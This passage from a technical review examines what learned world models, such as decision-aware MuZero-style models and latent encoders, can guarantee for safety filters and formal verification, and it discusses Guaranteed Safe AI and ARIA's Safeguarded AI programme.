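| Rewards to plan for | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that are necessary |
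|---|---|---|
| One | $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| $N$ fixed rewards, known only from samples | $\log(N)H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $\log(N)H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Every reward, given as a formula | $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| Every reward, known only from samples | no finite number | no finite number |

### Constraints announced after data collection

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) showed that a method for exploring without a reward also solves problems with constraints. Suppose there are $d$ signals, such as energy use and collisions, and the designer wants their expected totals to lie in some convex set, for example "energy at most 5 and collisions at most 0.1". After exploration, the algorithm repeatedly assigns a weight to each signal, plans the best policy for the weighted sum, runs that policy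 for one real episode and records the totals. It then shifts the weights towards the constraints that the totals violate. It finally outputs a random mixture of all the policies it planned. The reward-free data are enough for planning because each round only needs a good policy for some weighted sum of the signals.

The exploration takes about $\min\{d,S\}H^4SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small. With 1,000 states and five signals, the factor $\min\{d,S\}$ is 5 instead of 1,000. Because the sample size depends on the number of signals, the designer has to plan for that number in advance. When the designer announces the constraint, the algorithm needs only about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ further episodes, or 10,000 in the running example. An owner who adds a constraint against spilling the water bowl would not have to explore the house again, provided the records include whether the bowl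 is upright. Planning with only a model fitted to dust values would not have this guarantee.

The conditions exclude many safety rules. The guarantee covers expected totals, to within $\epsilon$, so it doesn't cover a rule that something must never happen. The agent draws one policy at random for each episode, and the guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, so some policies may break the limit as long as the others compensate. The further episodes are risky too, because the algorithm runs each candidate policy on the real system before it knows whether the policy is safe. In a small finite problem, the algorithm could probably evaluate the policies on the learned table instead, since Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers the evaluation of any policy, but this would add another error of up to $\epsilon$.

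### Many tasks and one model

For robots, the alternative to a reusable model is often imitation, in which a policy learns each task from expert demonstrations. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compared the two on $C$ tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards, giving each learner $K$ episodes in total. Using Jin and colleagues' theorem, they showed that a planner with a learned model falls short of the best policy by at most about $\sqrt{H^5S^2A/K}$ on every task. For any imitation learner, there is a problem on which its average shortfall is at least of order $HSC/K$, up to a ceiling of order $H$. The planner's bound does not depend on $C$ because every transition it observes is informative about all the tasks, while an expert's action is informative about only one.

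These bounds favour planning only when the number of tasks, $C$, exceeds about $H^4SA/\epsilon$, which is 3.2 billion in the example with 1,000 states. The planner's figure is an upper bound, so planning may be better with far fewer tasks, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The theorem also assumes that the planner can evaluate any task's reward at planning time, an assumption the paper calls "load-bearing". The planner's advantage in this theorem comes from its access to the rewards, not from knowing the dynamics. In the problem where imitation fails, every state leads back to itself whatever the agent does, so knowing the dynamics exactly would not help an imitation learner. If the planner had to learn each task's reward separately from samples, it would have the same lower bound as the imitation learner. In a second theorem, neither learner knows the rewards, but the rewards and the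 dynamics are linear in known features. The planner keeps its guarantee there, while simple classes of policy cannot represent the best behaviour across all tasks, however many demonstrations they receive.

In the robot system, the planner searches over futures predicted by a video model, and a vision-language model judges whether each one achieves the task. The researchers tested it on a real arm that had to place cans in a basket, without demonstrations. After they fine-tuned the video model on ten failed attempts, the system succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 10% for the same planner without predicted futures. This fits the theory, but a new constraint would also need a reliable judge, because an accurate video of the gripper hitting the basket doesn't improve safety if the judge misses the collision.

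### Agents that are good at many goals

Perhaps an agent could avoid the price of a general model by learning a policy for many goals directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's policy already encodes a model of its environment. They consider a finite environment that the agent fully observes and in which it can reach every state from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, and its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the policy can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ with

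$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method makes the agent choose between two mutually exclusive goals, and its first action shows which one it considers more likely to be achieved. For example, the delivery robot finds the hall crowded with probability 0.4. One could let it choose between meeting a crowd at most $k$ times in $n$ trips and meeting one more than $k$ times, then raise $k$ until its choice switches. The switch happens near $k = 0.4n$, so the value of $k/n$ at the switch approximates the probability.

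With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error on a transition probability of 0.4 is at most 0.073. For a transition with probability 0.001 the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so a competent agent may have learned nothing about it. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn rare transitions, and many hazards are rare. The theorem gives no useful bound when $n = 1$, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that nothing useful can be learned about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

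In their experiments, the recovered model improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals, and it was accurate even for agents that strongly violated the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to environments that the agent observes only in part, and shows that goals built from two different subgoals are enough. These results show that a capable agent contains the information in a world model, but not that it plans with one. They do imply that no training method can make an agent competent at a wide range of goals without it learning the dynamics, so a decision-aware model can leave the dynamics out only while its task stays narrow.

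### Why the bounds say little about deep networks

The tabular bounds treat every state as a separate case. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has more than $10^{1200}$ possible values, so a bound that grows with $S^2$ is useless for a robot with a camera. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar ones and may need far less data, but the theorems don't show how much less. The lower bounds also describe the worst case, in which an action can lead to a great many states. Modeling a robot arm whose next position is almost certain should take much less data. The factor of $S$ therefore doesn't estimate how much data a decision-aware network saves compared with a general one.

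*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the theory beyond tabular environments to those whose dynamics are linear in known features. With $d$ features, its algorithm needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes of exploration, regardless of the number of states. But the features must be able to represent the dynamics from the start, because more exploration will not add what they leave out.

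Deep methods meant to work for any reward make a similar assumption. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes one family that learns successor features, the expected discounted totals of a set of features under each policy. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the successor features immediately gives its value. Otherwise the method uses the closest weighted sum, which adds an error that more training on the same features does not remove. The paper distinguishes this reward error from errors in finding the best policy for the new reward and in the network's approximation.

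The data assumption also fails in practice. The bounds require an agent that deliberately visits everything it can reach, but Jeen (2024) notes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that real datasets are small and homogeneous. Jeen trained a deep method of this kind, forward-backward representations, on maze data. The method predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller and poorer, although the resulting policies earned little. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data and asked for policies to reach two goals. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal after a million training steps. A version that lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data reached both.

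## What a safety proof over a learned model requires

A safety check on a model applies to the real system only if the two are related in a way that preserves the conclusion. Average accuracy is too weak a relation because a model can be accurate on average and still miss a rare hazard. Formal verification, which proves properties of programs and machines mathematically, relies on two stronger relations, sound abstraction and bisimulation.

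### Sound abstraction and bisimulation

A model is a sound abstraction of a system if everything the system can do has a counterpart in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines this using a relation that assigns each real state to one or more model states. Whenever the real system can move from a state $x$ to a state $x'$, the model must be able to move from any counterpart of $x$ to some counterpart of $x'$. If the engineer also marks every counterpart of an unsafe real state as unsafe, then every real path to an accident can be matched, step by step from the start, by a path in the model. So if the model has no path to an unsafe state, the real system has none either.

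A sound model must include everything that can happen, but it may also include accidents that can't. A safety filter that uses such a model will then refuse some safe actions. A model in which any state can follow any other is sound, but a filter based on it would refuse every action.

Bisimulation is exact in both directions. It concerns models that merge several real states into one, as an encoder does. The designer lists the signals that matter, such as the reward and each constraint cost, and may merge states $x_1$ and $x_2$ only if, for every action $a$, every listed signal $c$ and every merged group $G$,

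$$c(x_1,a) = c(x_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{x' \in G} M(x' \mid x_1,a) = \sum_{x' \in G} M(x' \mid x_2,a).$$

The merged states then give the same signals now and have the same chances of reaching each group next. Any policy that acts on the groups therefore produces the same sequences of signals, with the same probabilities, in the merged model and in reality. This match covers "never" rules and limits on a single step as well as averages, but only for the signals the designer listed. If the designer lists only dust, states with the water bowl upright and tipped may share a group, and the merged model then can't be used to check for spills.

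### Why equal reward value gives neither

A value-equivalent model can break both relations. In the dust task, for example, it may treat the upright bowl and the tipped bowl as the same state. Once the designer lists a cost for spills, merging those states is not a bisimulation.

Even when reward is the only signal and there is no discounting, a value-equivalent model may merge a state that gives a reward of 10 now with one that gives a reward of 10 later. A bisimulation keeps them separate because their immediate rewards differ.

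Soundness fails because a value-equivalent model can assign zero probability to a real outcome, as it does for the crowded hall after Route A. A verifier that searches this model for a path into a crowded hall finds none, so its proof is correct for the model but doesn't hold in the building.

A sound model need not give the right values either. It may list the possible outcomes of an action without their probabilities, which is enough to rule out an accident but not to calculate an expected reward.

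Training the model on the constraint cost itself would close part of the gap. If the model gave the exact expected total of a non-negative cost for every policy, a policy with a total of zero in the model would never incur that cost in reality. This inference fails if the total is only approximately right.

### Certificates on a latent state

Safety filters for robots with cameras usually work on latent states. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images and a classifier that marks latent states as failures. They then used reinforcement learning inside the model to estimate the latent states from which the robot will fail whatever it does. Their filter switches to the safest action only when the robot is about to enter one of those states. They note that even a perfect solution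 would only assure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out when a guarantee about latent states extends to the real system. They count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. If the encoder leaves out the water bowl, every latent state could correspond to a real state in which the bowl has tipped, so none counts as safe. A filter that followed this rule would approve no actions, and the engineer would at least learn that the encoder is inadequate.

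The rule identifies the latent states that are safe now. To show that the system stays among them, Lutkus and colleagues use a barrier function $\varphi(z)$, which is nonnegative only on latent states $z$ that count as safe. The controller must ensure that, in the model, $\varphi$ never falls faster than $\alpha\varphi$ per unit of time, for some fixed rate $\alpha$. This limit shrinks to zero as $\varphi$ approaches zero, so $\varphi$ never becomes negative.

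The real latent state does not move exactly as the model predicts. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference, over all relevant states, between its true and predicted velocity, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\varphi$. The error can make $\varphi$ fall faster by at most $L\eta$, so in reality

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\varphi - L\eta.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at $\varphi = -L\eta/\alpha$, and $\varphi$ cannot fall below that level. The designer must therefore leave a margin of $L\eta/\alpha$, which is proportional to the error of the latent dynamics.

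Lutkus and colleagues tested this in a simulation of two cars that must stay 4.5 units apart. An unmodelled push of up to 1 unit of speed drove the cars together. With $\eta = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforced a distance of 5 units. The controlled car reached its target and kept the required distance. Their hand-written encoder keeps the relative position of the cars, so any states it merges have the same distance between the cars.

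The bound $\eta$ is a maximum error, whereas training usually reduces an average error. It also applies to the system under only one controller. A new policy takes the system to other states, where the error may be larger, so the engineer has to establish the margin again.

### What the encoder merges

A learned encoder may map a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, and the error of the latent dynamics does not reveal this. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system in which the latent model is exact and the latent barrier always indicates safety, while the real state becomes arbitrarily unsafe.

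Their system has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are like the setting of a burner and the temperature of a pan relative to a normal level. The pan heats in proportion to the setting and cools at rate $a$, so $x_2$ changes at the rate $x_1 - a x_2$. The state is unsafe when the true safety function, $h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, is negative. The encoder keeps only the burner setting, and the latent barrier is $\varphi = 1 - x_1$. The setting stays at 0.5, so the barrier also stays at 0.5 and the latent model makes no error. The pan starts at a temperature between −0.5 and 0.8.

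| Cooling rate $a$ | Highest temperature | Latent barrier | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0 or less | no limit | 0.5 | no limit |

Mootz and colleagues call the missing quantity the fibre defect, $D$. The fibre of a latent state is the set of real states that map to it. The defect is the largest amount by which true safety, among the reachable states of a fibre, falls below its value at a chosen reference state. With the pan at its normal temperature as the reference, $D$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ in the first row of the table, and subtracting it from the barrier gives the correct floor of 0.1. If the barrier never overstates safety at the reference states, true safety satisfies

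$$h \ge \varphi - D \ge -\left(\frac{L\eta}{\alpha} + D_{\max}\right),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest defect over all reachable latent states. This floor is negative, so the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and verify it again at the new boundary. If the burner's latent model also had an error worth a margin of 0.2, the filter would have to enforce $\varphi \ge 0.6$ in order to guarantee $\varphi \ge 0.4$, and a setting of 0.5 would no longer pass.

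Mootz and colleagues prove that no safety certificate exists for their system, with any finite margin, when a hidden variable leaves no trace in the latent state, grows without limit, and lowers true safety without limit as it grows. If safety stops falling at some point, a conservative certificate is possible. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, they show that a finite margin exists exactly when safety does not depend on any hidden direction that grows by itself. An engineer can test this condition before training a policy.

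In pole balancing, an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change has enough information to balance the pole and, on a frictionless cart, to predict those two values exactly. But safety also requires the cart to stay on its track, and the encoder discards the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories in which the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

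They also trained 30 pairs of encoders on recordings of an expert that balances the pole. The plain version learned to predict its own latent motion and to imitate the expert. The other had an extra loss term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. Both imitated the expert equally well, and the version with the extra term had slightly larger latent dynamics error on average. But the median estimated fibre defect was 0.032 with the extra term and 0.803 without it, where true safety is at most 1. After subtracting both margins, they could use the bound to certify some region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term, and for none of the 29 plain encoders that they could evaluate.

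All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the extra term had little effect on behaviour, but it improved what an engineer could hope to prove. The estimates come from samples, so they do not prove safety. Training also used the cart's true position, which is not available from images alone. The experiment still suggests that adding the term is a simple remedy when the designer knows the constraint before training.

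Engineers can also estimate the model's error while the robot runs. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Its filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius. The theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot has an accident. In the two runs on the cart, this comparison would show no error, because the latent state contains no information about the cart.

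### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making such proofs a general method for AI safety, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. In this method, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it fails to. The proof does not require anyone to understand how the AI system works inside.

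For this method, the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it need not describe the rest of the world. Where it cannot be exact, it should overestimate the possible harm. It must represent uncertainty, including kinds to which nobody can assign a probability, such as uncertainty about human behaviour. Here the paper suggests that the model should allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier should check each one. People should also be able to inspect the model.

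The paper ranks world models by the safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, one step above having no model. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and formally verified sound abstractions of physical laws are at level 4. A network trained on reward values would be at level 1 at best. If the constraint were outside its training, it would also fail the requirement to cover the relevant effects.

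Keeping the specification separate from the model should make the model reusable, as keeping the reward separate does for a likelihood-trained model. Specifications can also express more than a reward can, including rules about the order of events and comparisons with what would otherwise have happened.

### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that proofs apply to symbols and that no engineered physical system today has a proof of its real-world behaviour. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification covered bugs in the code, not the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

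The essay also questions whether anyone can build or initialise the necessary models. It argues that showing whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Even with a perfect model, a buyer would need to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool argued that formal verification still leaves someone to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker added that current tools cannot usefully verify networks with billions of parameters, and that treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant.

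Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proof can include the model's uncertainty, in response to the objection that the world is too complex. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This is demanding, since an error probability of 0.001 per step gives 90% over 100 steps and only 37% over 1,000. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

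Another reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem, that a world model can be recovered from an agent competent at many goals, gives this some support. But the recovered model may be wrong about rare events, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small enough to verify.

Some of the disagreement is about scope. In reply to the essay, one reader said that Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens. Such a proof does not require simulating a body, but it does not cover pathogens missing from the list.

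*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every compliant case once the cases become complex enough. A verifier that rejects some safe systems is still useful, because an engineer needs a proof for only one system and can choose a design that is easy to verify.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

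### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

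The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme no longer needed its own team to train specialised AI models, because general ones had improved faster than expected. In the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027.

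According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned call for further projects on physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will continue as planned. ARIA's theory teams still aim to build models that soundly overestimate what can happen in many domains.

ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI, not to a failure in modelling the physical world. But the new focus postpones the hardest test. A program is already a formal object, so a model of it can be close to exact, whereas a model of a kitchen or a power grid has to come from measurements. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still check. The objection about matching the world model to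 the world concerns those assumptions.

### Narrow models and broad ones

The two-car example shows a drawback of a model small enough to verify. Its latent state has three numbers, the relative position of the cars and the heading of the controlled one. Suppose the owner now forbids the controlled car to enter a loading bay. That car could be inside the bay at any relative position, so no latent state counts as safe under the new rule. The engineer needs a new encoder and latent model, then a new barrier with new margins.

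A broader model would include the bay from the start, but proofs about it are harder. For a given model, the largest error $\eta$ can only grow as the range of states widens, and the safety margin grows with it. Lutkus and colleagues found it hard to train a model that stayed accurate over a wide region, even for a cart and pole, which has just four variables. They also estimated the largest error on a grid of sampled states, which they say falls short of rigorous verification. A video model of a whole house has far more states to cover and far more parameters.

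A broad model stays sound without being accurate if it overestimates the set of possible outcomes, but the filter then blocks more actions. A designer therefore has to accept narrower coverage, fewer permitted actions or a weaker proof.

One way to limit the loss is to use separate models for planning and safety. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a self-driving car with a detailed specification for the situations its designers have modelled and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. Monitors switch to a backup controller if the assumptions no longer hold. In this design, a decision-aware model could propose actions without its own proof, provided that a safety filter can always substitute a safe action and the filter's model covers the hazards. Changing the reward would then leave the safety proof intact as long as the filter's guarantee holds for any proposed action, but a new constraint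 would still require the engineer to extend and verify the filter's model.

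## MuZero's model tested on policies it was not trained on

A safety filter that can replace any action needs correct predictions about actions the policy seldom takes. MuZero can be used to test whether a decision-aware model makes such predictions. Its loss trains the model on little beyond the behavior of the policy that collects its data, but its planner has to compare that policy with others to improve on it.

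### How MuZero learns and plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three networks. The encoder $h$ turns past observations, such as recent positions on a Go board, into a latent state $z^0$. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy, which gives each action a probability. Starting from real time $t$, the model can imagine any number of steps $k$:

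$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a_{t+k}), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k).$$

Training feeds the actions from a recorded stretch of play into the dynamics network and compares the predictions with what followed. The loss over $K$ imagined steps, apart from a penalty on large network weights, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{v}(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right].$$

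Here $u$ is the reward the agent received and $\pi$ is the set of action probabilities the planner produced at that step. The value target $G$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of the later ones. The loss has no term comparing a predicted latent state with the later observation, so the latent state can omit anything that doesn't help predict these three quantities.

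To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined action sequences. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the tree until it reaches an action it has not tried there. It then adds the predicted value to the running averages of the actions along its path. At each latent state $z$ it picks the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a) + c\,p(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

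where $Q$ is the average value found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, and $c$ is about 1.25. The probability $p(a \mid z)$ is the policy prior.

Suppose 49 simulations have passed through a state with four actions, and none has tried action $a$. If the prior gives $a$ a probability of 1%, its score is $1.25 \times 0.01 \times 7$, or about 0.09, and any action with an average value of 0.5 scores higher. If the prior gives every action 25%, the score of $a$ is about 2.2. No action already tried can score that high, so the search tries $a$ next.

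MuZero chooses actions according to how often its search tried each one, and it trains its policy prior to match these counts. Because the search concentrates on actions to which the prior gives high probability, the recorded data contain mostly actions that the agent was already likely to choose.

MuZero's model works very well on the original task. In Go, MuZero matched a program with a perfect simulator even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

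### Errors on other policies

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately MuZero's model predicts the value of a policy. The researchers trained 30 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent at several points in training. All three environments were deterministic.

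Take a starting state and a sequence of $h$ actions. The environment pays rewards $r_{t+k}$ along the sequence, and the model predicts rewards $\hat{r}_{t+k}$. The value prediction error is

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|.$$

In Cart Pole the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up. If a sequence of ten actions drops the pole after seven steps and the model predicts a reward of 1 at all ten, the predicted total is 10 and the actual total is 7, so the error is 3, ignoring the discount. To measure the error for a policy, He and colleagues averaged the predicted and actual totals over the action sequences the policy would take, then compared the two averages. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so a small error for a policy does not show that the model is right about each sequence.

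The test also favours the model because the researchers obtained each policy's actions by running it on the true states, then fed those actions to the model. An engineer without a simulator could not do this with a policy that acts on images, because MuZero's model doesn't produce images.

Even so, the model was not value equivalent for the agent's own policy. Its error was close to zero over one or two steps but grew with the horizon in all three environments. The longest horizons, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, matched the number of imagined steps in training.

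He and colleagues ranked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by its probability under the agent's policy. The error was larger for less probable sequences in every environment and at every stage of training they examined. The trend seemed to strengthen with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable.

A sensible policy would never choose many of those sequences, so the researchers also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

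These measurements show how large the model's errors are, but a planner only needs the model to rank policies correctly. If a model overestimated the value of every policy by the same amount, it would do badly on this test, yet a planner using it would still choose the best policy. He and colleagues therefore had to run the planner to find out whether the errors harm planning.

### The policy prior as protection

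The search used a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. It replaced the value network's estimates with the rewards from random actions played out in the model, so that the result depended on the dynamics network. In Cart Pole, this search had some success with the learned model, but far less than with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

With the policy prior restored, planning in the learned model beat the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it never beat the prior's choices. In Cart Pole agents trained for 2,000 steps, the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's value errors along the imagined trajectories were smaller than under a uniform prior. Besides saving simulations, the prior therefore keeps the planner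 away from actions the model is wrong about.

Experiments with *VPFlow*, a newer system that learns to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings, show the same protection. It trains a policy that stays close to the recorded actions, then searches among the actions this policy can generate. Across 30 datasets, the policy alone reached 28.0% of its goals. Adding a standard search over all possible actions lowered this to 10.0%, while restricting the same search to the policy's actions raised it to 40.2%. *VPFlow*'s own search method, under the same restriction, reached 52.1%.

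The prior also limits the effect of errors in the value function. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave trained MuZero agents the true simulator but replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior probability. Performance collapsed. The value function was the only learned component still in use, so they concluded that it is probably least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes.

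This protection doesn't extend to safety checks, because a counterfactual check has to evaluate the actions that the prior steers the planner away from. A safety filter's substitute action, such as an emergency stop, is often one of these.

A high score is not evidence that the model is good enough, because a strong agent may depend very little on its model. In experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, agents that used search during training but not afterwards still reached a median of 90% of full MuZero's performance. By the end of training, the policy network had gained most of the benefit of planning.

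### Whether the loss is to blame

He and colleagues expected errors on unfamiliar policies because the model learns from data that earlier policies collected. Any model trained on such narrow data might show the same weakness, as Lambert and colleagues' likelihood-trained models of pole balancing did. He and colleagues did not train a likelihood model for comparison, and did not vary the loss or the breadth of the data separately. They suggest that losses based on reconstructing observations, or on matching predicted latent states to encoded ones, may generalise better when data are scarce, but leave testing this to future work.

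Results from recorded data suggest that coverage matters. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that MuZero, trained only on recorded Atari games, improved consistently as it used more of the recordings, from 1% to 10% and beyond. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced this method's tree search with a single imagined step and scored 43% higher on the same benchmark. Model errors that accumulate over longer searches would explain this gain, but neither paper isolates the effect of the loss.

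Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations to MuZero in five environments. The agent started learning sooner in four of them. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, a version that used search only to compute training targets earned reward only with the extra loss. Otherwise, final performance barely changed. The extra loss seems to have improved the model, but the researchers did not measure the model's errors on policies it was not trained on.

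In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games with a decoder that reconstructs observations. In the Atari games, they also trained the model to match its predicted latent states to encoded ones. The model's errors still grew with the number of imagined steps, and they were generally larger on positions from the start of training, when weaker policies were playing, than on recent ones. Training the model to reconstruct observations therefore did not remove its weakness on less familiar states, but without the same measurements on plain MuZero, one can't tell whether the decoder helped.

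The same study helps explain why MuZero plays well despite these errors. In Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over 15 or 30 imagined steps cancelled much of the error. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, performance fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations. The search trees for Gomoku also contained impossible moves, such as a stone placed on an occupied point. A check that relies on imagined moves following the rules could therefore fail even when the predicted value is right.

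*VPFlow* compares losses more cleanly, keeping the architecture and planner the same and replacing the value loss with one that matches predicted latent states to encoded ones. The prediction error fell by one to eight orders of magnitude, but the success rate did not improve on any of the four datasets. On one set of manipulation tasks it dropped from 78.4% to 28.0%. On another, with camera images, it dropped from 79.2% to zero because the encoder learned a trivial latent state that was easy to predict. Latent-prediction methods normally include a safeguard against this, and *VPFlow* has none, so the comparison disadvantages them. *VPFlow* also learns values for many different goals, a much larger set of functions than MuZero's single task provides.

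Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, found an advantage for pure latent prediction on a simulated running robot. The paper compared TD-MPC2, whose training relies heavily on rewards and values, with LeWorldModel, which learns only to predict its own next latent state. After five steps, the error on observable quantities, in units of their normal variation, was 0.84 for TD-MPC2 and 0.38 for LeWorldModel. The comparison covers one environment and uses recorded episodes instead of a range of new policies, and the two models differ in more than their loss.

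Vakalis also found that the largest of five sizes of TD-MPC2 earned almost nothing on the running task. Its error in predicting rewards was 0.091, not far above the 0.028 to 0.053 of the others, but its error in predicting latent states was 2.62, against 0.91 or less. An engineer who looks only at raw reward error could therefore miss the failure. The reward and value errors also tracked performance once they were rescaled by their normal variation.

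Training a model for prediction does not by itself make it reliable on unfamiliar policies. *WorldGym* (2025) reports that a video model overestimated the value of policies outside its training distribution, although it still ranked them correctly.

The searches may also have failed because the planner looked too far ahead. He and colleagues trained the models on sequences of ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, but let the planner look up to 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. The search with a uniform prior had some success only in Cart Pole, where the planner went little further than the training sequences. In Lunar Lander it went almost 13 times as far, and errors that build up over so many steps could account for much of the failure there, whatever the policy. In Breakout, removing the prior did no more damage with the learned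 model than with the true dynamics, so that failure is weak evidence against the model. Repeating the search at the training length, with both losses and the same data, would separate these explanations.

### What random outcomes add

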